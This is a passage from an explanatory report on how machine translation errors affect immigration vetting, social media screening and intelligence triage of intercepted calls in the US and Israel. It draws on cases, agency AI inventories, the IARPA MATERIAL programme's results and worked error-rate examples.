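Bulldozers are normal on building sites, and this one looked threatening only to someone who already believed the caption. But attackers had used bulldozers to run people over in the past, so the photograph seemed to confirm the translation. The false translation also affected how people read the rest of his page. Israel National News mentioned a memorial post for the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the emblem of Fatah (the party that runs the Palestinian Authority) and posts praising stone-throwers, as if they supported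 the suspicion of a planned attack.

Most reports say that he wrote "good morning", but he did not use the standard Arabic greeting, which a beginner would recognise. Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log examined the image for *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) and identified the word as يصبحهم (*yusabbihhum*). It literally means "may he make them spend the morning", and is probably short for a colloquial blessing that asks God to give people a good morning. It is rare in formal writing, so the software's training data probably contained few examples.

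| Possible cause | What the software would have read | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It replaced one letter | يذبحهم, "he will slaughter them" | "Hurt" is a much milder word |
| It dropped one letter | يصبهم, which can mean "hurt them" | Nobody outside Facebook could check |
| It chose a rare dictionary meaning | The same verb in the sense "attack in the morning" | Everyday Arabic does not use this sense |

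News reports disagree about the error too. Magid writes that one letter separates the greeting from "hurt them". An AFP story in Arab News, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), found no apparent similarity between the greeting and the Hebrew or English phrases. But the software could have confused two Arabic words, so that comparison doesn't rule out a one-letter mistake. Haaretz blamed an "English transliteration" that looked like the verb "to hurt". This puzzled a Language Log writer, because translating Arabic does not require spelling it in Latin letters.

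The dropped letter is the simplest explanation, since it accounts for the one-letter difference and the word "hurt". Facebook apologised to the man and his family but did not give a cause in the statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. The Hebrew version may have been translated from the English one, because translation systems often go through English when they have little text that pairs the source and target languages. The Hebrew verb in the image can mean to harm or to strike, and a related noun is a common word for a terrorist attack.

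The harm came from a translation error that nobody checked, though an Arabic speaker could have corrected it in seconds. The arrest did not depend on a classifier flagging this post.

### Google Translate and refugees' posts

In 2019 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, described an internal manual from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which processes refugee claims and many other immigration applications. In the manual, USCIS told officers that free online services such as Google's were "the most efficient approach" to translating posts, and gave step-by-step instructions for using Google Translate. The International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid group, had obtained the manual through a public records request.

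The manual covered refugees joining a spouse or parent who already had refugee status in the United States. The country admitted 1,679 such people in 2017, about 3% of that year's refugees. USCIS did not tell ProPublica whether it used the same procedure for anyone else, or whether the manual was still in force.

Google warned users that its service was not "intended to replace human translators". USCIS had reached a similar conclusion in its own trials of social media vetting. A draft review of one trial found that automatic translation "was not sufficient". Another review, from June 2016, concerned two cases in which officers had found potentially damaging posts, and concluded that fully vetting them required a native Arabic speaker who also knew the region's culture, religion and terrorist groups.

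ProPublica asked language professors to put casual tweets into Google Translate and compare the results with their own readings. One Urdu tweet fondly recalled getting spankings and love from the writer's parents. Google's version was "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." A satirical Persian tweet mocked Iranian officials whose close relatives live in the West. It showed members of the country's elite raising their hands, with the question "Whose child lives in America?" Google translated the question as "When will you taste America?" and Microsoft's service translated it as "Who is the American?"

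A few hand-picked tweets cannot provide an error rate, and translation software has improved since 2019. But an officer can tell that a garbled phrase about windy love is a mistranslation, whereas "hurt them" is clear and grammatical. Newer systems produce more fluent text, which can make their remaining mistakes harder to notice. In 2023, Instagram inserted "terrorist" into Palestinian users' profiles. The software may have picked up an association from prejudiced text online, according to 404 Media.

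The manual acknowledged that online translation services might occasionally fail on dialect or colloquial language, and left officers to decide whether to request an expert translation. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told ProPublica that an officer who doesn't know the language is unlikely to recognise when a post needs a second look.

A USCIS spokeswoman replied that reviewing public posts was "a common sense measure to strengthen our vetting procedures". The agency had also said it would not refuse to resettle a refugee based on social media information alone. That rule limits the damage from a mistranslation only if the other evidence doesn't depend on the mistranslation. The bulldozer photograph, for example, would have counted as additional evidence.

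Courts can sometimes correct such errors. In 2017 a highway patrol trooper in Kansas used Google Translate to ask a Mexican man, in Spanish, for permission to search his car. A federal judge threw out the evidence from the search because the man had not fully understood the questions. He could challenge the translation because he knew about it and his case came before a judge.

### AI screening of travellers and visa holders

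USCIS screened social media in 11,740 cases in the 2018 fiscal year. American officials now check the accounts of many more people. The government has required student visa applicants to make their profiles public since 2025, and it later applied the same rule to skilled workers on H-1B visas. In October 2026 it extended the rule to foreign journalists and some other professionals, according to IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026).

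The State Department issues visas, while the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the agencies that deal with people at the border and inside the country. Public documents describe several AI tools at these agencies:

- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses software from the vendor NexisXplore to search social media, translate text and recognise objects in images. DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, an entry in the department's public list of its AI systems, gives a start date of January 2025.
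- CBP also uses a tool called Babel X. Immigration Impact reports that it translates and analyses posts connected to specific travellers, and Cozen O'Connor's *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* adds that it performs sentiment analysis, which estimates the attitude or emotion in a text.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, bought licences for Zignal Labs. This platform scans eight billion posts a day, according to Neowin's *ICE now using AI software*.
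- ICE also has a Microsoft-based tool that translates speech during immigration interviews. It went into use in June 2025, but the public list did not say so until July 2026, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) points out.

In its *30-Day Public Comment Response Matrix*, published in November 2025, USCIS said it did not use AI for social media vetting. Two weeks later it announced a vetting centre that would use AI to review pending applications and recheck approved ones, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025). The two statements could both be true if the centre's AI examines records other than social media. The law firm Fredrikson reports that the centre also leads an operation to recheck refugees' claims and that USCIS has increased social media vetting.

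### Languages, error rates and court cases

The public documents contain little about languages. DHS's entry for the NexisXplore tool says that the training data came from public websites and represented "an array of possible language types and vernaculars", but it names no language and gives no error rate. The section on possible harms mentions that the software could mislabel an object, but not that it could mistranslate a sentence.

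DHS rated this tool "high-impact", a category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. In its 2025 list, the department gave this rating to 35 of its law enforcement uses of AI, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Federal rules required agencies to test such systems and assess their effects by 3 April 2026, or stop using them. The original entry for NexisXplore listed both steps as in progress, more than a year after CBP began using it. DHS filled in most of the missing information on its high-impact systems in July, three months after the deadline.

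The public may learn little about a tool's performance even after it has been tested. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16% of the contractor-supplied systems in the 2024 inventory had any information about performance. A single overall score would also not show whether a tool worked worse in Pashto than in Spanish.

Consequential systems can also go without a high-impact label. ICE uses a language model to summarise tips from the public and help staff find urgent ones, and DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* rates this use as not high-impact. Yet tips can pass on translation errors. Israeli police reportedly acted on complaints from residents who had seen a mistranslated post.

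The main court case about AI screening concerns opinions rather than accuracy. Three labour unions sued in October 2025 over what they call mass surveillance of noncitizens' speech. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), which the digital rights group filed for the unions in May, alleges that the government uses AI to find visa holders and permanent residents who express views it dislikes. The alleged targets include hostility towards American culture and "making light of" the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. In spring 2026 the unions were still opposing dismissal of the case, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (2026).

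If the allegations are true, accurate software would make the problem worse by finding more people who expressed lawful opinions. Poor translation would add people who never expressed those opinions. Whether a post makes light of a death depends heavily on its tone, which translation can easily lose, as the Persian tweet shows.

In another case, a federal judge halted a policy that let officials refuse or revoke visas because of a person's work in content moderation, fact-checking or misinformation research. Officers had orders to look for such work in applicants' CVs and public profiles. The judge found in July 2026 that the policy discriminated against people for their views, according to Biz Legal Services (2026). This ruling did not concern software accuracy either.

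### Finding ten threats in a million posts

Real threats are so rare that even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency screens a million posts in each of two languages, and each million contains ten real threats. The classifier works better in language A than in language B.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
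| Threats flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Threats missed | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless posts flagged | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.14% |

About one in 112 flags in language A is a real threat, compared with one in 715 in language B. Overall accuracy is above 99% in both languages, so a vendor could advertise either result. For half of the flags in language A to be real threats, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than nine of the million posts.

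The false alarms also make it harder to find the real threats. If an agency has time to read 1,000 flagged posts in each language, in no particular order, it will find about nine threats in language A but only one or two in language B, where it will have read only a fifth of the flagged posts. Poor accuracy therefore harms both the people who write in language B and anyone endangered by the threats the agency misses.

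A small error rate per post can become a large error rate per person. American immigration forms ask about social media accounts from the past five years, and an applicant may have written hundreds of posts. If a harmless applicant has written 200, the classifier has an 18% chance of flagging at least one in language A and a 63% chance in language B. As with false strikes on Facebook, real errors would probably cluster on certain people, so fewer applicants would be flagged than these figures suggest, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

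Human review can remove most false alarms if the reviewer reads the original text. Suppose a fluent reviewer correctly dismisses 99% of the 5,000 harmless posts in language B, leaving 50. A reviewer who sees only the machine's translation may dismiss 80%, leaving 1,000. The second reviewer reads the same text that caused many of the flags, so the check is not independent. DHS has nevertheless treated human review as a reason to rate a system as not affecting people's rights. Just Security criticises this reasoning for a CBP system that detects people at the border, because the system is meant to set off the steps that lead to their detention.

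### The agencies' case for screening

USCIS argues that criminals and terrorists have sometimes revealed their intentions on social media, and that posts can expose fraud or confirm what applicants write about their work, travel and identity. It opposes limiting checks to people already under suspicion, because the checks are meant to find threats that do not appear in other records. The State Department gives a narrower reason. A spokesperson told Reuters that it checks applicants' online presence to ensure that they are eligible for a visa under American law.

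The agencies also point to the consequences of missing an attacker. In late November 2025 prosecutors charged an Afghan national with shooting two National Guard members. The government then halted many immigration applications and ordered new checks on approved ones, according to Michigan Public (2025). USCIS announced its vetting centre soon afterwards. In their public arguments, the agencies give no figures on how many threats social media screening has found, so outsiders cannot weigh its benefits against its mistakes.

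On accuracy, USCIS says that trained officers make every decision, that posts are only one part of the evidence, and that its staff have long experience with foreign-language documents. CBP also has an officer review its software's results. These safeguards matter because a flag that leads only to a careful second look does an innocent person little harm. Leon Rodriguez, who directed USCIS from 2014 to 2017, told The Washington Times that AI could serve as a first screening tool but was not close to matching a trained officer's judgement.

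Machine translation also lets an agency search posts in languages that few of its staff can read. It would be impractical for people to translate every post, but much easier for them to check the few that might lead to an arrest or refusal. ICE's deportation staff already had access to human language services in 135 languages, at a cost of $4.5 million in fiscal year 2024, according to ICE (2025).

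### What a false security flag costs

An officer who misreads a post can take away someone's freedom, job or chance to join their family, which a platform's moderator cannot. The Palestinian worker spent only a few hours in custody, but he was arrested at his workplace, and a news site had already described him as a suspected attacker.

Under rules the State Department introduced in 2025, officers must formally refuse student visa applicants who otherwise qualify, then check their online presence before making a final decision, according to National Law Review. If that check wrongly flags an applicant, the refusal can last past the start of the course, even if the applicant eventually gets the visa.

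People can correct a mistake only if they learn about it. USCIS says it generally shows applicants any damaging posts before refusing them and lets them respond, including with a certified English translation. That chance to respond would probably have cleared up a case like the "good morning" post. But the agency makes an exception for "discretionary overseas denials", which can leave people abroad without one. Refugees whom USCIS rejects can ask for a review, but their advocates told ProPublica that they usually receive little detail about the reasons. The USCIS promise does not bind the State Department, and American courts rarely review a visa officer's refusal.

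CBP states in its entry for the NexisXplore tool that an appeal process exists. But a traveller who knows only that an officer turned them away cannot use it to explain that a joke was mistranslated. The flag may also remain on record after the decision, since one CBP social media tool keeps personal information for 75 years, according to New America.

Fear of such mistakes can affect people whom no system has flagged. The unions' complaint describes noncitizens deleting accounts, avoiding protests and leaving union positions, mainly because they fear punishment for their opinions. People who write in a language that officers read through machine translation have a further reason to stay silent, because even a harmless post might be mistranslated as a threat.

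## Sorting foreign-language intercepts for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies collect far more foreign-language phone calls, voice messages and texts than their linguists can review. Software transcribes the speech, translates it and ranks the results so that analysts can start with the items most likely to matter. An error at any step can hide a threat or make a harmless person look like one.

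An American research programme has measured how well such systems work in nine languages with little training data. The best-documented use in war is by the Israeli military. One of its officers described a mistranslation that could have put harmless people on target lists.

### From a phone call to an analyst

Agencies triage calls in much the same way as written messages, but speech recognition software first turns the audio into text. After software translates the text, a search program looks for the analyst's terms or a classifier scores the text, and the system ranks the calls.

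In the simplest version, each step receives only the previous step's output, so a word lost early cannot be recovered. Suppose a call contains one key term, such as the name of a weapon, and errors at different steps are independent.

| Chance that the term survives each step | After speech recognition | After translation | After search |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |

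A difference of 15 percentage points at each step becomes a difference of about 35 points by the time the analyst sees the list.

Real errors are not independent, because slang that is rare in the training data will often cause mistakes in both transcription and translation. Ordinary words therefore survive more often than the table suggests, and slang less often. If the speakers use a term three times and each mention has a 51% chance of surviving, at least one reaches the analyst 88% of the time, but repetition does not help if the software makes the same mistake every time.

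The software can also add words that nobody said. If speech recognition, translation and search each wrongly introduced a suspicious term into 0.1% of harmless calls, analysts would get about 3,000 false alarms per million calls, far more than the number of real threats. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) report in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation, that OpenAI has acknowledged its speech model Whisper can invent text, including violent rhetoric.

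Checking a recording takes longer than checking a text because people cannot skim audio. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021), a survey of the field, also reports that speech translation was less accurate than text translation, so analysts had more errors to catch in recordings.

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

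Word error rate treats all words alike, so a transcript with an error rate of only 5% can be useless if one of the wrong words is the name of a weapon. The measure is also hard to apply to Arabic dialects, which have no standard spelling. A correct transcript may spell a word differently from the reference transcript, and the usual count treats the difference as an error.

### The MATERIAL programme

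IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called MATERIAL (Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language). It aimed to let analysts search foreign-language texts and recordings in English and receive short English summaries of the results, "regardless of their language expertise" (IARPA, 2022).

The programme covered Bulgarian, Farsi, Georgian, Kazakh, Lithuanian, Pashto, Somali, Swahili and Tagalog. IARPA kept each language secret until it released the data, so that research teams would have to build systems quickly. The teams received only about 40 hours of transcribed speech per language, mostly phone calls, according to *Improving low-resource ASR performance with untranscribed out-of-domain data* (2021), though they could add material from the web.

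For every query, a team's system gave each document a score from 0 to 1. The team also had to choose a threshold, as NIST's *Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan* explains, because IARPA judged the set of documents the system returned and not only their order. The score for a query was:

score = 1 − (share of relevant documents missed + 40 × share of irrelevant documents returned)

IARPA averaged this over all queries. A perfect system scores 1 and a system that returns nothing scores 0. The lowest possible score is −40, for a system that returns every irrelevant document and no relevant ones.

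Even with the factor of 40 on false alarms, the scoring rule favours returning too much, because irrelevant documents are so common. In a collection of 10,000 documents with 10 relevant ones, each miss lowers the score by 0.1 and each false alarm lowers it by 0.004. One miss therefore counts as much as 25 false alarms, and a team maximises its expected score by returning every document with at least a 4% chance of being relevant. This makes sense for an agency that fears missing an attack, but the score does not include the harm to someone whose innocent call the system returns.

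### Results by language

In *Beyond Ranked Lists* (2025), Agarwal, Barry and colleagues reported scores for the programme's last three languages. They built SARAL, one of the three systems, and did not name the teams behind the other two.

| Language | SARAL: text | SARAL: speech | Team A: text | Team A: speech | Team B: text | Team B: speech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Farsi | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
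| Kazakh | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Georgian | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Every system did worse on speech than on text in every language, by 0.10 on average. One would expect this from an extra processing step, although the recordings may also have been harder to search for other reasons.

Georgian had SARAL's best speech score and Team A's worst, so the scores do not show which language was hardest. Those two scores differed by 0.14, more than any two languages differed within one system's speech results. The language an agency served worst would therefore have depended on which system it bought.

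A score also does not show how many documents a system missed. SARAL's 0.72 for Farsi speech could mean that it missed 28% of the relevant recordings and returned no irrelevant ones, or that it missed 8% and returned 0.5% of the irrelevant ones. In the second case, the system would return about nine relevant recordings and 50 irrelevant ones from the collection of 10,000 documents above, a precision of about 16%.

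SARAL kept several possible readings of each sentence so that errors compounded less. It ran several translation systems and estimated the probability that each English search term matched the original. For speech, it also used the speech recogniser's alternative words and their probabilities. If the recogniser's first choice was wrong but its second was right, the search could still find the recording.

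Speech recognisers produced a stream of words that software had to divide into sentences before translation. *Subtitles to Segmentation* (2020) describes a way to improve this step in Bulgarian and Lithuanian. In one test on Lithuanian, it raised the retrieval score by 0.125, although the standard measure of translation quality did not improve. On everyday Lithuanian conversation, only one of the three translation systems scored above zero, so by IARPA's rule the other two were no more useful than returning nothing.

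A comparison across the programme's languages found that retrieval quality depended much more on the amount of training data for speech recognition and translation than on how similar a language was to English in sound or grammar. *HateDay*, however, found no significant relationship between the amount of labelled hate speech and accuracy. The two findings concern different kinds of data. A system needs enough recordings and translations to process a language at all, while labelled hate speech only helps it judge the processed text.

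The summaries could also mislead analysts. NIST's plan specifies that a summary should show why a document is relevant to the query, rather than what the whole document is about. If the software mistranslates a word and matches it to the query, a summary that meets this standard will present the mistranslation as the reason to read the document.

These systems are several years old, and newer ones would probably score higher. Researchers could test this with the *MATERIAL Swahili-English Language Pack* (2026), which the Linguistic Data Consortium added to its catalogue in January 2026. It contains 112 hours of Swahili phone calls, with transcripts, translations and queries.

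### Arabic translation errors in Israeli targeting

The Israeli military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance, an intelligence officer told the Associated Press. The military can then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. One of these, Lavender, scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, using intercepted calls among other evidence. A mistranslated call could therefore mislead the analyst who reads it and also raise a person's score.

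One officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In his example, the software chose the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher, and the person checking the translation did not notice at first. The officer, who was there by chance, caught the error. Otherwise, people talking about payments could have ended up on target lists.

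The same officer found that the only incriminating item in several people's profiles was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. It listed at least 1,000 students taking school exams in one part of Gaza. The mistake was about what the document was, and may not have involved translation.

Both stories rely on one anonymous officer. The reporters interviewed six current or former members of the military and 14 current or former employees of technology companies, most of them anonymously. The evidence that the military used the software is stronger. Internal Microsoft data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools after October 2023. In a statement reported by the Associated Press, Microsoft later confirmed that it had supplied AI services, including translation, but it would not explain how the military used them to select targets.

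The investigation did not trace any death to a mistranslation. Its most detailed case is an air strike in Lebanon in November 2023 that killed three girls and their grandmother. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed that it was a mistake, but nobody established where the error occurred. The military denied using AI during the strike but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

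The military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target, and that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". The review is the right safeguard, but the person checking the translation initially missed the "payment" error, and checking the original audio takes an extra step.

Reviewers also have less time for each case. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer, said that up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single air strike, while the military now approved hundreds a week. He warned that some officers might be afraid to contradict the software.

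### The 2026 dispute over human control

The argument resumed in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) wrote in *‘NAZA’* that they based the film on interviews with 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They concluded that the mass killing of civilians in Gaza was intentional, not an accidental result of the war.

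The military called the film misleading. In a reply quoted by Ben Kimon (2026) in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, it said that AI had never independently selected targets, that authorised intelligence officers identify them, and that operational commanders decide whether to strike. It described Lavender as a database that assists analysts, not a list of approved targets.

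Unnamed security officials had given more detail to the same reporter for *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט* (2026). They acknowledged that the military used algorithms to incriminate people but said at least two people were involved before any strike.

These statements do not settle whether translation errors affect targets, because an officer can make every decision and still base it on a false translation. The military also objected that the film's interviewees mostly knew only the early intelligence stages, not the later planning and approval of strikes. But translation happens in the early stages, and those who approve a strike can correct a mistake only if someone checks the original Arabic. In its seven-point reply, the military did not mention translation or give an error rate.

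### A language model trained on intercepted calls

Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic surveillance unit, has been building its own language model for spoken Arabic. A joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian revealed the details in 2025. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the model was in use yet.

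The evidence for the project includes a public lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who introduced himself as the project's leader. He said his team had tried to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever had. He said existing models could process standard Arabic but not the spoken dialects, so the military needed a model based "on the dialects that hate us". Three anonymous security sources confirmed that the model existed. The figure of 100 billion words of training text comes from one anonymous source.

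Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of its employees had worked on the project as reservists. OpenAI had refused to give the unit direct access to its model, but the military later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft.

The unit already used smaller models to transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and sort it. Anonymous sources said these models looked for Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. One source mentioned a model that searched for words suggesting "troublemaking". Commanders in the West Bank could read the translations and choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres.

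This seems to conflict with the rule that an Arabic speaker must review translated calls. Both accounts could be true, because the military said the rule applied to intelligence used to identify a target, while the sources were describing arrests. If so, people facing arrest in the West Bank had less protection from a mistranslation than the rule gives people facing an air strike. The Palestinian worker arrested over his "good morning" post in 2017 was released within hours, but several sources said a vague suspicion could now be enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be extended, and involves no charge or trial.

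The military did not answer the reporters' specific questions. It said professionals led a "rigorous process" to ensure "maximum accuracy" in its use of technology. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's cloud services, after +972 Magazine revealed that the unit had used Microsoft's servers to store millions of intercepted Palestinian calls.

### Better accuracy and more surveillance

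There is a good technical case for training on dialect. Software trained mainly on formal Arabic has few examples of how people talk on the phone, and MATERIAL's results suggest that more speech recognition and translation data improves retrieval. A model trained on thousands of everyday conversations that include "payment" would be less likely to mistake the word for part of a weapon when Palestinians talk about money.

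The main objection is to the source of the training data. Conversations are valuable for training when they are ordinary, and one security source described a call asking someone to come outside a school as "gold" for the model. Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, objected that the military was taking highly personal information from people not suspected of any crime to build a tool that could later help establish suspicion. Nadim Nashif, who directs 7amleh, called the practice a violation of Palestinians' rights.

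An agency can collect dialect data without intercepting calls by commissioning recordings, as when the contractor Appen produced the Swahili conversations for MATERIAL. But at 150 words a minute, 112 hours of speech is only about a million words, roughly 1/100,000 of the reported training data for Unit 8200's model. Commissioned recordings may be enough to improve a speech recogniser, but they could not supply a large language model with that much text.

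The second objection is that better software can lead to more mistaken arrests if the military uses it on more people. Suppose an existing system flags 200 people as threats and is right about half of them. A better system flags 1,000 people and is right about 80% of them, but the number of people wrongly flagged doubles from 100 to 200. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the scale of arrests in the West Bank was a more pressing problem than accuracy.

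People may also check a system less carefully as it improves. Campbell said people who use such tools but didn't develop them tend to trust them more. Sources told +972 Magazine, in its earlier reporting on Lavender, that soldiers treated its results "as if it were a human decision", although they knew of a 10% error rate. Goshen saw benefits in asking a model questions about scattered intelligence but warned that its answers often made no sense.

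If the agency uses the dialect-trained model to recheck existing suspects, fewer harmless people should come under suspicion, but the number could rise if it uses the model to search everyone's calls. No published test compares the errors of Unit 8200's tools before and after the dialect training.

### Company claims and unpublished error rates

AI companies now advertise language skills to intelligence agencies. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, advertises "enhanced proficiency in languages and dialects critical to national security operations". Agencies were already using the models when Anthropic announced them, and Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) dates the announcement to June 2025. The announcement names no language or dialect and gives no test results. Only people working in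 classified environments can use the models, so outside researchers cannot test the claim.

Raytheon, a defence contractor, made the more ambitious claim in 2022 that users of its search system could understand the context and meaning of foreign documents without speaking the language, according to C4ISRNET's *Here's how intelligence agencies can search foreign documents without learning the language* (2022). Raytheon developed and tested the system with the nine MATERIAL languages. Even a high retrieval score would not show that users understand the documents, because it measures only whether the system finds the right ones.

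No intelligence agency appears to publish error rates by language for the systems it uses on intercepts. The MATERIAL scores are the closest substitute, but they come from research prototypes tested on prepared collections.

Agencies have a reason to keep accuracy figures for each dialect secret, since publishing them could show an adversary which dialect the software handles worst. They can still give the figures to courts or legislative committees in confidence. Native speakers of each dialect would have to check a random sample of calls to produce these figures.
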